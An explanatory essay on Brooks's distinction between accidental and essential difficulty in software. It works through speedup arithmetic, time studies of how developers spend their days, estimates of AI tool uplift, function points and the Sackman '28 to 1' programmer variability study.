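# Accidental and essential difficulty: what programming tools have done for productivity, and what machine learning research keeps hard

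## What did Brooks mean by accidental and essential difficulty?

Frederick P. Brooks Jr., an American computer scientist, divided the difficulty of making software into two parts, essential and accidental. Essential difficulty belongs to the problem or the design and would remain even if every tool were perfect. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools and methods programmers use to carry out the design, such as an awkward programming language, a slow machine, or two programs that cannot read each other's files. Later writers often call the two "essential complexity" and "accidental complexity". Brooks drew the distinction to support a forecast about productivity, meaning how much software people produce for the work they put in.

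Brooks came to the subject as a manager. At IBM he ran the development of the System/360 line of computers, and in 1964 he took over OS/360, the operating system for those machines. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, his 1975 book of essays on software projects, he recalled that OS/360 came out late, used more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. He later chaired a study of military software for the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, and that experience led to an invited paper for a computing conference in Dublin. In that paper, *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) compared the software project to a werewolf, because it looks familiar until it turns into a monster of missed schedules and blown budgets. Managers wanted a silver bullet, a single development that would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade, but Brooks saw none coming.

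### The essence and the accidents

Brooks defines the essence of a piece of software as a construct of interlocking concepts: data sets, the relationships among data items, algorithms, and function calls. In a payroll program, for example, the rule for overtime and the way it combines with the rule for sick pay stay the same in any programming language. The construct is abstract in that sense, but it must also be exact in every detail. The accidents are the work of representing the construct in a programming language and fitting it onto a real machine with limited speed and memory.

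Brooks classed specification, design and the testing of the design as essential, and he believed they were the hard part of building software. He granted that programmers still made syntax errors, but he considered these "fuzz" compared with the conceptual errors in most systems.

The word "accidental" misled some readers. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refired*, a chapter added to the anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1995) explained that he had meant something close to "incidental", not "by chance" or "unfortunate". The usage goes back to Aristotle, for whom an accident is a quality that a thing has but that isn't part of its nature. Brooks also denied that he was belittling the accidental part. He borrowed from the novelist Dorothy Sayers a division of all creative work into forming the idea, implementing it in a real medium, and interacting with the people who use it. "Accident"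 was his name for the implementing, which can involve a great deal of skilled labour.

### Why the essence stays hard

Brooks gave four properties of software that no tool removes: complexity, conformity, changeability and invisibility. The payroll program can illustrate all of them.

Software is complex partly because its parts rarely repeat. When programmers notice two similar parts of a program, they merge them into one routine, so a larger program contains more different parts, whereas a larger building mostly contains more of the same bricks. The parts also interact. If ten yes-or-no facts about an employee affect their pay, such as whether they work part-time or are on sick leave, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and an eleventh fact doubles the number. A physicist's model can be useful even if it leaves out most of the detail, but a payroll program that leaves out sick leave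 pays people the wrong amount.

Some of the complexity is also arbitrary, which is what Brooks meant by conformity. The payroll program has to fill in the tax authority's form and produce the file the bank accepts, and different people designed the two without consulting each other. Redesigning the payroll program alone cannot simplify those demands.

Changeability follows from success, because users who like a program extend it to new cases, and a good program outlives the machine it was written for. A payroll system, for example, has to change when the firm starts using it to forecast labour costs, when the legislature alters the tax bands, and when new printers arrive. Carmakers rarely alter cars they have already sold, but people expect software to change, partly because changing it looks easy.

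Invisibility, the least obvious of the four, means that a program's design has no one natural picture. An architect has a floor plan, on which a contradiction shows up as two walls in one place. For the payroll program, one can draw which routines call which, which routines read the salary table, or the order of the month-end steps, but no single drawing holds all of these. Designers therefore lose a powerful aid to thinking and to explaining their ideas to each other. In a long reply to the paper in 1992, the computer scientist David Harel objected that good visual notations improve engineers' thinking. Brooks largely agreed and said he valued diagrams as aids to design, but he kept to the narrower point that no one diagram is the natural picture of a design.

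### What the past breakthroughs removed

Brooks had to explain how the previous decades had brought large gains if the hard part stayed hard. He argued that the three advances he thought most fruitful had each removed an accidental difficulty, and that the gains from each were limited.

High-level languages, in which one statement stands for many machine instructions, came first in his ranking. He reported that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, though he cited no measurement. Such a language frees the programmer from thinking about registers, bits, branches and disk channels, none of which is part of the rule for overtime. But the most it can do is supply every construct the programmer has in mind, and after that a richer language only adds more to learn. He therefore expected little from the features of Ada, the much-promoted new language of the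 1980s, since the big gain had already come from the first move away from programming in machine instructions.

Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once from their own terminals. Before it, programmers submitted a job as part of a batch and forgot details of their thinking while they waited for the result. The wait had nothing to do with the problem they were solving. Brooks could also put a limit on the benefit of shortening it, since people do not notice delays below about 100 milliseconds and gain nothing from faster responses.

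Unified programming environments gave programs common file formats, shared libraries and ways to feed one program's output into another. Unix and Interlisp were the first such environments in wide use. Programs that could always have worked together in principle now did so in practice. Brooks thought that the big problems of this type were already solved, and that the return on further work on environments "must be marginal".

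He applied the same test to the hopes of his own day. He expected faster workstations to help, but judged that thinking would still be the main activity of a programmer's day even if machines became ten times faster. Program verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, fell short because the hardest part is arriving at a complete and consistent specification. He was as doubtful about artificial intelligence, though coding agents have since made that an open question again.

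### Three claims of different strength

Readers of Brooks tend to run together three claims, and evidence that sinks one of them can leave the others afloat.

Brooks's most famous claim is his 1986 forecast that no single development in technology or management promised, by itself, a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. In March 1995, with a year left, he thought the prediction was safe. He said he would most readily change his mind if a genuine independent user reported a tenfold gain from one method, tool or product. He also made a bolder claim with no time limit, that the nature of software makes it unlikely there will ever be a silver bullet.

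Brooks's forecast depends on the accidental share, *f*, which is the fraction of total working time spent on accidental difficulty. If a job takes ten hours and nine of them are accidental, a tool that removes all nine leaves one hour, a tenfold gain. If fewer than nine are accidental, removing them all gives less than a tenfold gain. Brooks called this arithmetic indisputable. He also made the factual claim that *f* is below nine tenths, and remarked in 1995 that nobody who had answered him, publicly or privately, had put it that high. Even if *f* is below nine tenths, the forecast does not follow, because the limit applies only to tools that reduce accidental difficulty. It would not apply to a development that let people skip some of the essential work.

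Brooks's strongest claim is that the accidental share is about half or less. With *f* at one half, the ten-hour job still takes five hours after all accidental difficulty is gone, so tools that only remove accidental difficulty can at most double output. Brooks gave this figure in the 1995 chapter, where he called it his opinion "and that is all". In 1986 he had said only that he believed the conceptual parts of the task now took most of the time. A tool that tripled output on ordinary work purely by removing accidental difficulty would refute the claim about half, but not the nine-tenths claim or the forecast.

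The publishing history may have helped to blur the three. The magazine *Computer* reprinted the paper in 1987 and gave it wide circulation, but that version lacks the abstract that opens the 1995 reprint, where Brooks states the nine-tenths condition plainly. In the 1987 version, the condition appears only in a passage on object-oriented programming, a style that groups data with the operations allowed on it. Brooks wrote there that the style could give a tenfold gain only if unnecessary type specification in the languages of the time made up nine tenths of the work, which he doubted.

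Brooks thought measurement could in principle settle whether *f* is a half or nine tenths. He also explained how to classify bugs. A programmer who forgot that some employees have two jobs has made a conceptual error, and the time spent on it counts as essential, while a mistake in handling memory is an error of representation. But he had little data. His notes to the chapter mention one study that found writing software requirements to be about 80% intellectual and 20% clerical, and another that found much the same for maintaining applications. He knew of no attempt to measure the whole job. The two studies also don't match his categories exactly, because working out what an obscure compiler error means is intellectual work but still accidental.

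In 1995 Brooks printed a figure that is hard to reconcile with his own estimate. The consultant Ed Yourdon had told him that he saw people getting a fivefold improvement from workstations and software tools. Suppose a team that used to take ten hours over a job now takes two, and still spends one of the two on accidental work. If the tools removed only accidental difficulty, nine of the original ten hours were accidental, which is the share that Brooks said nobody had claimed. Yourdon was reporting an impression, possibly of unusual teams, and the tools may also have saved some thinking. His remark still suggests that *f* varies a good deal from place to place and falls as tools improve, so any estimate of it needs a date.

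### How Brooks expected to get tenfold anyway

Brooks also predicted that a disciplined effort to develop and spread the many innovations already under way should bring an order-of-magnitude improvement. This is consistent with a twofold ceiling on the gains from removing accidental difficulty, because not all of those innovations were tools for removing it. If perfect tools give a factor of two, the other factor of five has to come from doing less of the essential work or doing it better, and Brooks had four proposals for that.

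Brooks's most radical proposal was to buy software instead of building it. A $100,000 package cost about as much as one programmer for a year, and the buyer had it at once. He wrote that in 1960 the owner of a $2 million computer could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. By the 1980s the owner of a $50,000 office machine could not, and changed the firm's payroll procedures to suit the package. Buying a package removes essential difficulty, partly because the software no longer has to conform to the firm's procedures.

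His second proposal was rapid prototyping. Clients do not know exactly what they want, and Brooks thought they could not specify a modern program completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. A prototype performs the main functions but does not handle exceptional cases, so the client can find conceptual mistakes early, when they are easier to fix.

Brooks also urged developers to grow a system step by step, an idea he took from the software engineer Harlan Mills. The team first makes a program that runs but does nothing useful, then fills in one part at a time, keeping the system working at every stage. Brooks tried this with students in his laboratory course and found that teams could grow much more complex systems in four months than they could build. He had no control group, but he said that nothing in the past decade had changed his own practice so much.

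Finally, he wanted firms to find and train great designers, and to pay and honour them as they did great managers. He wrote that the best designers produce faster, smaller and simpler structures with less effort, and that the gap between great and average designers is close to tenfold.

The option of buying software makes Brooks's forecast somewhat harder to defend. He observed that having *n* copies of a program in use effectively multiplies its developers' productivity by *n*. By that measure, a package with a hundred customers raises productivity a hundredfold, which sounds much like a silver bullet. Brooks called the mass market the most profound long-run trend in software engineering, but he did not explain why it fell outside his prediction. The forecast is easier to defend if productivity means what a team achieves on the software it writes itself.

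By 1995 Brooks thought the combined tenfold forecast was, if anything, too optimistic. Tom DeMarco, another consultant, told him that he had not seen any organisation achieve it. Code reuse had also spread more slowly than Brooks had hoped, partly because a component fit for others to use costs two or three times as much to make as a one-off. But he still looked to larger prebuilt modules for the next big gain. *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (Brooks, 1995) argued that programmers who only choose and connect such modules avoid the work of writing individual statements and the chances for error that come with it. His view had changed little by 2007, when a conference panel marked the paper's twentieth anniversary. *No Silver Bullet: Software Engineering Reloaded* (Fraser and Mancl, 2008) reported that he held that useful solutions must address the inherent complexity of software, and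 that object-oriented techniques had come closest to doing so.

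## How much can tools gain if only part of the work is accidental?

Brooks's condition, that tools can give a tenfold gain only if at least nine tenths of the work is accidental, is one case of a general formula. Brooks began from what he called the productivity equation, which adds up the time for each component of a task:

time of task = Σ (frequency of component *i*) × (time per occurrence of component *i*)

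Work on the payroll program might include recompiling the code, looking up the name of a library routine, and settling what a tax rule means. Recompiling fifty times at three minutes each adds 150 minutes to the total. A faster compiler reduces that time but not the time spent settling the tax rule.

To turn the sum into a bound, sort the components into accidental and essential ones and call the total time *T*. Accidental work then takes *fT*, and essential work takes (1 − *f*)*T*. A tool that makes the accidental work *s* times faster cuts its time to *fT*/*s* and leaves the essential time alone. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

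speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

As *s* grows without limit, *f*/*s* approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − *f*). Speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part took. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with many processors.

| Accidental share *f* | Speedup if accidental work goes 10 times faster | Speedup if accidental work takes no time |
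|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1.18 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 10 |

If one sixth of the work is accidental, a tool that does that part ten times faster achieves nearly all the possible gain, and eliminating the accidental work entirely adds about 2%. If nine tenths is accidental, the same tool makes the whole job only a little over five times faster, because the essential tenth now takes more than half of the remaining time. For a tenfold gain overall, about 91% of the work would have to be accidental if the tool did that part a hundred times faster, and all of it would have to be accidental if the tool did it ten times faster.

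The formula also gives the smallest accidental share that could explain a given speedup. If a tool that only removes accidental difficulty makes people *S* times faster, accidental work must have taken at least 1 − 1/*S* of their time beforehand, which is half for a twofold gain and four fifths for a fivefold one. Each such tool also leaves less accidental work for the next one to remove. If half of a ten-hour job is accidental and a tool makes that half ten times faster, the job takes five and a half hours, of which half an hour is accidental. Later tools of the same kind can then make people at most 10% faster.

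Capers Jones, who chaired the consultancy Software Productivity Research, used this reasoning to explain why better programming languages help less than people expect. Jones (1996), in *Programming Languages Table*, ranked languages by level, which doubles when a language needs half as many statements for the same function. A program that takes 1,000 statements in COBOL, a widely used business language, takes 500 in a language of twice the level. Jones put coding at about 30% of the effort on most large projects. If halving the statements halves the coding effort, total effort falls by 15%, and doubling the level again saves only another 7.5% of the original effort. By the formula, the project goes 1.18 times as fast after the first doubling and 1.29 times as fast after the second, with a ceiling of 1.43. Jones offered the 30% as a round figure, and his calculation assumes that a better language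 can remove any part of the coding.

### What programmers spend their time on

Nobody seems to have measured *f* itself. Researchers have measured how programmers spend their time, and their figures for coding range from about a tenth of the week to more than half, depending on what they count as coding and as part of the week.

Brooks's figure is near the bottom of that range. In "Calling the Shot", a chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that coding was "only one-sixth or so of the problem", with planning and testing making up the rest. He was warning managers against estimating a whole project by multiplying the coding estimate, because any error would be multiplied too. The one-sixth figure is a planner's rule of thumb that isn't based on logged hours.

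The same chapter describes a case in which people did log their hours. Charles Portman managed a software division in Manchester for the British computer maker ICL, and his teams were taking about twice as long over each job as they had estimated, even though experienced teams had broken the work into several hundred subtasks and estimated each one. Portman asked the teams to keep daily logs, which showed that they spent only half of the working week on programming and debugging. Machine downtime, urgent unrelated jobs, meetings, paperwork, sickness and personal time filled the rest and accounted for the entire overrun. The teams had estimated the work about right but overestimated how many hours a week they would have for it. On Portman's figures, a tool that made programming and debugging instantaneous would at most have doubled output.

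In surveys at Microsoft, developers reported spending a much smaller share of their time on coding than Portman's logs recorded for programming and debugging together. Meyer, Barr and colleagues collected 5,971 responses from the company's developers about how they spent their workdays for *Today was a Good Day*. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) compares the typical day in that study with the days of developers working from home during the pandemic. Coding took 17% of the typical day and 18% to 20% of the day at home. Bug fixing took 14% of the typical day and 10% to 11% of the day at home, and meetings took 15% of the typical day and 8% to 10% of the day at home.

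Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, found a still smaller share when they surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in the summer of 2024. Coding new features took about 11% of the week, meetings and other communication 12%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing code 5%. Eleven smaller activities, including writing tests, security compliance and answering support tickets, together took more than half of the week. The developers said they would ideally spend 20% of their week on coding and 15% on design. These figures are rough because only 8% of the people invited replied, they reported their own hours, and the company was in the middle of a security drive.

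The answer depends a lot on how coding is defined. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) contrasts the 11% with an industry survey in which developers spent more than 60% of their time on coding, including related work such as debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The wider definition can't explain the whole gap, because coding, debugging and refactoring together take up at most about a quarter of the week in the Microsoft survey. The two surveys must also have reached different kinds of developer or asked the question differently.

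Developers spend much of their day understanding existing code. For *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018) logged the computer activity of developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies and analysed 3,148 hours of work by 78 of them. The software recorded activity in web browsers and document editors as well as in programming tools, and the researchers sorted it into navigation, editing, comprehension and other. Reading code while idly moving the mouse, for example, counted as comprehension.

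Xia and colleagues found that comprehension took about 58% of developers' logged time on average. The share was larger for junior developers than for senior ones, and larger on projects in maintenance than on projects still in development. Earlier studies put the share at 35% for ten people in a controlled experiment and at 70% for eighteen people, most of them not professionals. But Xia and colleagues left out meetings and idle periods. Their logs average about 40 hours per developer over ten working days, so on an eight-hour day comprehension took closer to 30% of the time at work.

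These percentages are also less exact than they look, because developers switch activities so often. Meyer, Barton and colleagues (2017), in *The Work Life of Developers*, recorded which program was active on the computers of 20 developers at four companies, checking every ten seconds for an average of 11 workdays each. Outside meetings, the developers switched activity after less than two minutes on average. When someone spends forty seconds on a web page while fixing a bug, a researcher could reasonably count the time as searching, reading or debugging. Switching also slows developers down, which a breakdown by activity doesn't show. The paper cites earlier work by Parnin and Rugaber, who found that programmers resumed only one in ten interrupted programming tasks within a minute.

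New tools also add work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) used labelled screen recordings of 74 programming tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent time instead on writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, and they were idle slightly more. These activities add terms to Brooks's sum, so the accidental work as a whole speeds up less than the typing does. If a tool cuts 20 hours of coding to two but adds four hours of prompting and checking, *s* is 3.3, and a 40-hour job takes 26 hours instead of the 22 it would take without the added work.

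### Coding time is not the accidental share

These percentages can't be used directly as *f* in the formula, because time studies sort hours by activity, while Brooks sorted them by where the difficulty comes from.

Some of the time spent coding goes to essential work. A programmer typing in the overtime rule may notice that nobody has said what happens when an employee changes jobs in the middle of a month. She works out an answer, checks it against the other rules and continues typing. A time log would count all of this as coding, although she spent most of the time on specification.

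A good deal of accidental difficulty also falls outside coding. Examples include Portman's machine downtime and setting up a development environment, the programs and settings a developer needs before any code will run. Kumar and colleagues compared the time developers spent on each activity with the time they wanted to spend. Developers who spent more time than they wanted on their environment tended to rate their week as less productive, and this was the strongest of the statistically reliable negative associations. The finding is a correlation between self-reports, but it fits common complaints from developers.

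Comprehension involves both kinds of difficulty. Finding out which tax rule a piece of code implements is essential work for anyone who has to change the rule. Deciphering a previous programmer's cryptic names or searching for a document that has moved is accidental. Xia and colleagues recommended tools for finding and improving poor code and documentation, which makes sense only if better tools could remove part of the 58%. They did not estimate how large that part is. Debugging also involves both kinds, since Brooks's rule treats conceptual mistakes as essential and representational mistakes as accidental.

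Two teams that spend the same amount of time coding can have very different accidental shares. Suppose two teams each spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week on coding, which is Jones's 30%. The first team spends eight of those hours struggling with the language and its libraries, and loses another six hours to tool trouble during the rest of the week. Its accidental share is 14 hours out of 40, or 35%, so perfect tools would make it at most 1.54 times as fast. The second team works in a language it knows well and does most of its design thinking while writing code. Only three of its coding hours and one other hour are accidental, so its accidental share is 10% and perfect tools would make it at most 1.11 times as fast.

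A percentage from a time study can still be used to calculate the most a particular tool could speed up the work. The calculation needs only the share of time the tool shortens, not the reason the rest is unaffected. If a tool speeds up only the writing of new features, and that takes 11% of the week, the week's work can go at most 1.12 times faster. A company can therefore buy a tool that makes coding much quicker and see little change in its output. That limit doesn't apply to a tool that also shortens debugging, test-writing and code review.

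### When the mix of work changes

All of these ceilings hold only if people go on doing the same work in the same proportions. Suppose a programmer spends half of a 40-hour week on design and half on coding, and a tool makes coding ten times faster. She could do the old week's work in 22 hours, but she may instead work all 40, spending 16 hours on design and 24 on coding.

| | Design | Coding | Total | Time the same output would take without the tool |
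|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix, without the tool | 20 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Old mix, with the tool | 20 hours | 2 hours | 22 hours | 40 hours |
| New mix, with the tool | 16 hours | 24 hours | 40 hours | 256 hours |

The 24 hours of coding would once have taken 240, so the new week contains 256 hours of work at the old speeds. Her speedup is 1.8 on the old mix of work and 6.4 on the new one, and both figures are correct. The formula gives the 1.8, which measures how much faster she does the work she used to do. The 6.4 measures how much longer her present work would have taken without the tool. Neither figure measures how much more valuable her week has become.

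METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that the gain in value normally lies between the two figures, here 1.8 and 6.4. With the tool, she could have kept the old proportions and done 1.8 times as much of everything in 40 hours. If she chose the new mix because she thought it better, it must be worth at least 1.8 times the old week. Without the tool, she could have used the new proportions and produced 1/6.4 of the new week's output in 40 hours. She chose the old mix instead, so the old week must have been worth at least that much, and the new week is worth at most 6.4 times as much.

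*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the conditions for this. People must divide their time to get the most value, and doing twice as much of every task must be worth twice as much. Economists know the result from measuring the cost of living. Inflation calculated from last year's shopping basket differs from inflation calculated from this year's, and the true rate lies between them. A. A. Konüs published the inequalities in 1924.

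Where the gain falls between the limits depends on how well one kind of work can substitute for the other. METR's worked example takes the value of a person's output to be the square root of the two kinds of work multiplied together. The programmer's old week is then worth 20 (the square root of 20 × 20) and her new week about 62 (the square root of 16 × 240), a gain of 3.1 times. If every hour of design called for a fixed amount of code, extra code would be worthless and the gain would stay at 1.8. Brooks had this situation in mind, where a team must both design and write a particular program. The gain can be larger for code that needs little fresh design, such as a small internal tool or a translation of an old program into a new language.

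The gap between the limits widens as the tool improves. METR also considers an engineer who takes one hour to produce a document and five to make a code change, until AI cuts the code change to one hour. The engineer gains 67% on the old mix of work and 200% on the new one. By the square-root rule, the gain in value is 124%.

In extreme cases the figure for the new mix is almost useless as a measure of value. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because it has become quick to do. Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps once an AI model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app took him minutes instead of months, but he had built essentially none before, so they cannot have been worth much to him.

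The assumption about the mix of work also affects estimates for whole economies. According to METR, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that people regularly use Claude, an AI chatbot, for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it makes those tasks five times faster. With a fixed mix, Brooks's formula gives a gain of about 10%. Tamkin and McCrory got roughly 17% because they assumed that people do more of a task as it gets quicker, and so spend the same share of their time on it. METR thinks 17% is probably too high, because the fivefold speedup comes from requests that people chose to bring to the chatbot, and the rest of the work in the same category may speed up much less.

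METR cautions that these limits may not hold. People divide their time according to how much faster they think a tool makes them, and they can be wrong. They may also spend hours on a tool now to be quicker with it next year. If either effect is large enough, the figure for the new mix could fall below the figure for the old one. The programmer Dan Luu has raised a more basic objection to Brooks, that tools create kinds of work nobody did before. Cheaper software may also lead people to want more of it. Neither point changes the arithmetic for a fixed piece of work, but both make it a poor guide to what programmers will be doing ten years later.

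### Writing time and running time

Some programs take much longer to run than to write, and a tool that saves writing time may lose more when the program runs. Kennedy, Koelbel and Schreiber (2004), in *Defining and Measuring the Productivity of Programming Languages*, were concerned with scientific computing on large parallel machines, where this happens often. They wrote the time to solve a problem as

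*T* = *I* + *rE*

where *I* is the time to implement the program, *E* is the average time for one run, and *r* is a weight that grows with the number of runs. A new language changes both parts. Its relative power, ρ, is the old implementation time divided by the new one, and its efficiency, ε, is the old running time divided by the new one. High-level languages usually have a power above 1 and an efficiency below 1.

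Suppose a simulation takes 100 hours to write and then runs 300 times for an hour each. A language that halves the writing time without changing the running time cuts the total from 400 hours to 350, a speedup of 1.14. Brooks's formula gives the same answer if *f* is replaced by the share of time spent writing, which is a quarter. If programs in the new language also run at half the speed, the total rises to 650 hours, about 1.6 times the original.

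Kennedy and colleagues combined the two effects in one expression for productivity:

productivity = (ρ + ε*X*) / (1 + *X*)

Here *X* is total running time divided by writing time, both in the new language. A language with twice the power and half the efficiency is 1.25 times as productive as the old one when *X* is 1, and equally productive when *X* is 2. If its efficiency is three quarters, it is more productive until *X* reaches 4. Scientists can also spend more time writing a program to make it run faster. The paper's example is a program that takes five times as long to rewrite for many processors but then runs 50 times faster. If running time still exceeds writing time after the change, productivity is at least 25 times higher.

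This explains why scientists at the time often wrote a first version in Matlab, a convenient language for numerical work, and then rewrote serious programs in a lower-level one. The model counts an hour of machine time the same as an hour of programmer time, although a programmer can often do something else while a program runs. When money matters more than how soon the answer arrives, Kennedy and colleagues suggest putting the costs of programming and machine time into the same equation. Programmers still have to estimate *r*, and they usually can't know how many times a program will run until they retire it, so they have to guess when to stop tuning it for speed.

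## Why is programmer productivity so hard to measure?

Calculating a tool's speedup requires timing the same work with and without it. On real projects almost nobody writes the same program twice, so managers and researchers divide a measure of output by the effort that went into it. For decades the usual measure was lines of code, partly because a computer can count them.

*Cross-language productivity comparisons* (Sommerville, 2008) uses an invented example to show how badly this can mislead. Two teams build the same embedded system (software that runs inside a device), one in assembly language and the other in C, a high-level language.

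| | Assembly language | C |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the program | 5,000 lines | 1,500 lines |
| Analysis, design and documentation | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Coding | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Testing | 10 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Total | 28 weeks (7 months) | 20 weeks (5 months) |
| Lines per month | 714 | 300 |

Measured in lines per month, the C team is less than half as productive as the assembly team, yet it delivers the same system two months earlier. This mismatch arises mainly because one line of C replaces more than three lines of assembly language in this example. Sommerville attributes it to dividing lines of code, which measure only coding, by the time spent on every phase. That can't be the whole explanation, because the assembly team also writes more lines per week of coding, 625 against 375.

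Any tool that shortens programs produces the same distortion. By Jones's figures, a language that halves the number of statements cuts the effort on a large project by 15%, so lines per month fall by about 41% even though the project takes less work. The computer scientist Fernando Corbató suggested that programmers write roughly the same number of lines a day in any language. If so, productivity measured in lines shows no gain from high-level languages.

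Researchers have also disagreed about what to count. *Understanding Software Productivity* (Scacchi, 1995) reviewed a dozen major studies. One, at the telecommunications company ITT, counted instructions to the compiler but not comments or blank lines. Another, at IBM, divided lines of code by the staff time for the whole project without recording how much of that time was spent coding. Scacchi concluded that "how and what you measure determines how much productivity improvement you see".

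### Counting what the program does

Allan Albrecht of IBM published an alternative in 1979. Function points measure the size of a program by what it does for its user, whatever language the programmers choose. Albrecht, in *Measuring Application Development and Maintenance*, a guideline he drafted for IBM in 1983, lists five things to count:

- external inputs, which add or change data (3, 4 or 6 points each)
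- external outputs, such as reports and messages (4, 5 or 7 points)
- external inquiries, which get an immediate answer and change nothing (3, 4 or 6 points)
- logical internal files, the groups of data that the program maintains (7, 10 or 15 points)
- external interface files, which the program shares with other programs (5, 7 or 10 points)

The three scores are for simple, average and complex items. A small version of the payroll program might come out like this:

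| Item | Type | Complexity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter hours worked | Input | Average | 4 |
| Change an employee's address | Input | Simple | 3 |
| Change the pay rules | Input | Complex | 6 |
| Payslip | Output | Average | 5 |
| Annual tax report | Output | Complex | 7 |
| Employee records | Internal file | Average | 10 |
| Pay history | Internal file | Simple | 7 |
| Payments file for the bank | Interface file | Simple | 5 |
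| Look up an old payslip | Inquiry | Simple | 3 |
| Total | | | 50 |

The counter then rates 14 general characteristics of the program, such as a high transaction rate or ease of installation, from 0 for no influence to 5 for strong influence. The adjustment factor is 0.65 plus 0.01 times the sum of the ratings, so it runs from 0.65 to 1.35. If the payroll program's ratings add up to 25, the factor is 0.90 and the program has 45 function points. A team that builds it in seven months delivers 6.4 points a month, and a team that takes five months delivers 9, so the quicker team now scores higher.

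People can count function points once the external design is settled, before anyone writes code, and a user who knows nothing about programming can check the count. Under Albrecht's rules, a team also gets credit for the functions of a package it buys and installs, as long as the requirements called for them. Function points can therefore reflect the gain that Brooks expected from buying software instead of building it, which a count of lines written would miss.

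But the counter has to make many judgements. Rating every item in the payroll table simple would give a total of 39, and rating every item complex would give 78. With the adjustment factor at its two extremes, the same nine items could score anything from 25 to 105. Trained counters using detailed rules would agree much more closely, but counting takes them time. *Automating Output Size and Software Reuse Metrics* (1993) describes productivity measurement as "discouragingly labor-intensive and expensive" and proposes software to do the counting. Rival counting methods also appeared, and according to COSMIC's *The idea of Allan Albrecht*, four of them became international standards in 2002 and 2003 under a policy of letting the market decide.

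Scacchi doubted Albrecht's own results. Albrecht compared 24 business applications that IBM developers built between 1974 and 1978 and reported that productivity had tripled. Scacchi noted that Albrecht didn't explain where the weights came from, and that as department manager he had told his supervisors to collect the data, which gave them a reason to show improvement. Scacchi also suspected that well-structured code earns more function points than badly structured code for the same specification. That objection seems weaker, at least against the 1983 rules, because they count what crosses the program's boundary and ignore how the code is arranged.

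A more serious problem for research software is that function points come from business data processing. A program that trains a machine learning model might read one shared file of examples, maintain one file for the model and print one report on its accuracy. Those three items score between 16 and 32 points whether the training method comes from a textbook or took a year to invent. "Complex processing" is one of the 14 characteristics and can add at most 0.05 to the adjustment factor, or less than two points here.

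### Twelve programmers and a ratio of 28 to 1

Researchers can avoid counting output by giving several people the same task and timing them. Sackman, Erikson and Grant did this at the System Development Corporation to find out whether time-sharing was worth its extra cost over batch processing. In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), they said they believed their studies were the first to measure programmers under controlled conditions on standard tasks.

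Their main experiment involved 12 professional programmers with an average of seven years' experience. Each wrote two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations typed at a terminal and one to find the only path through a 20-by-20-cell maze. Six people debugged the algebra program online, at a terminal, and the maze program offline. The other six did the reverse, so each person served as their own control. The researchers simulated the offline condition by having programmers hand in a written request and wait two hours for each run. Debugging began when a program compiled without serious errors and ended when it handled a standard set of test inputs correctly. The recorded hours included the waiting.

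The programmers debugged between 50% and 300% faster online, but used about 30% less computer time offline. The statistical evidence was weak because there were so few people. The difference in debugging hours was not significant in the raw data. It reached the 10% level when the researchers took square roots, which reduces the influence of very slow people, and the 2.5% level when they also allowed for each person's coding speed. In a second experiment, nine trainees solved two easier problems and also debugged faster when they could interact with the machine. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 13% of the time.

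The comparison may be biased in both directions. Dickey, in *Programmer Variability* (1981), reanalysed the results of the eight people who already knew the high-level language used in the experiment. He found the online system 2.53 times as fast, mainly because of the two-hour wait, so a computer centre with a shorter wait would presumably have seen a smaller gain. But the online system was also poor. Lampson, in *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, a response to the first report of the experiment, noted that changing one line meant recompiling the whole program, which took 10 or 15 minutes at the terminal. On a better system it would take about 10 seconds. He thought the roughly twofold advantage was only a qualitative indication.

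The experiment became famous for how much its programmers differed. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. Debugging the maze program took between 1 and 26 hours. Coding times for the two programs varied by 16 to 1 and 25 to 1, and program sizes varied by 5 or 6 to 1. Sackman and colleagues called these differences perhaps their most important practical finding, and urged employers to develop tests that would detect poor performers.

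The ratio of 28 to 1 reflects differences in tools and working conditions as well as in programmers. According to Dickey, the person who took 170 hours had worked offline in machine language, while the person who took 6 had worked online in a high-level language. He estimated that only about 5 to 1 was due to the programmers themselves. By then the larger figure had spread from a 1968 NATO conference to the trade press and many books, and Dickey lists *The Mythical Man-Month* among the works that repeated it.

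Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, got higher figures than Dickey, but still well below 28. The ratio fell to 14 to 1 when he compared only people who had worked under the same condition, and to 9.5 to 1 when he also left out those who had used assembly language. He also objected to comparing the best person with the worst, because that ratio tends to grow with the number of people tested, as somebody always takes a little longer. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) gives an example from a later data set of Prechelt's. Among people who solved one problem in Java, the slowest took 17 times as long as the fastest, but the person at the 75th percentile took only 2.55 times as long as the person at the 25th.

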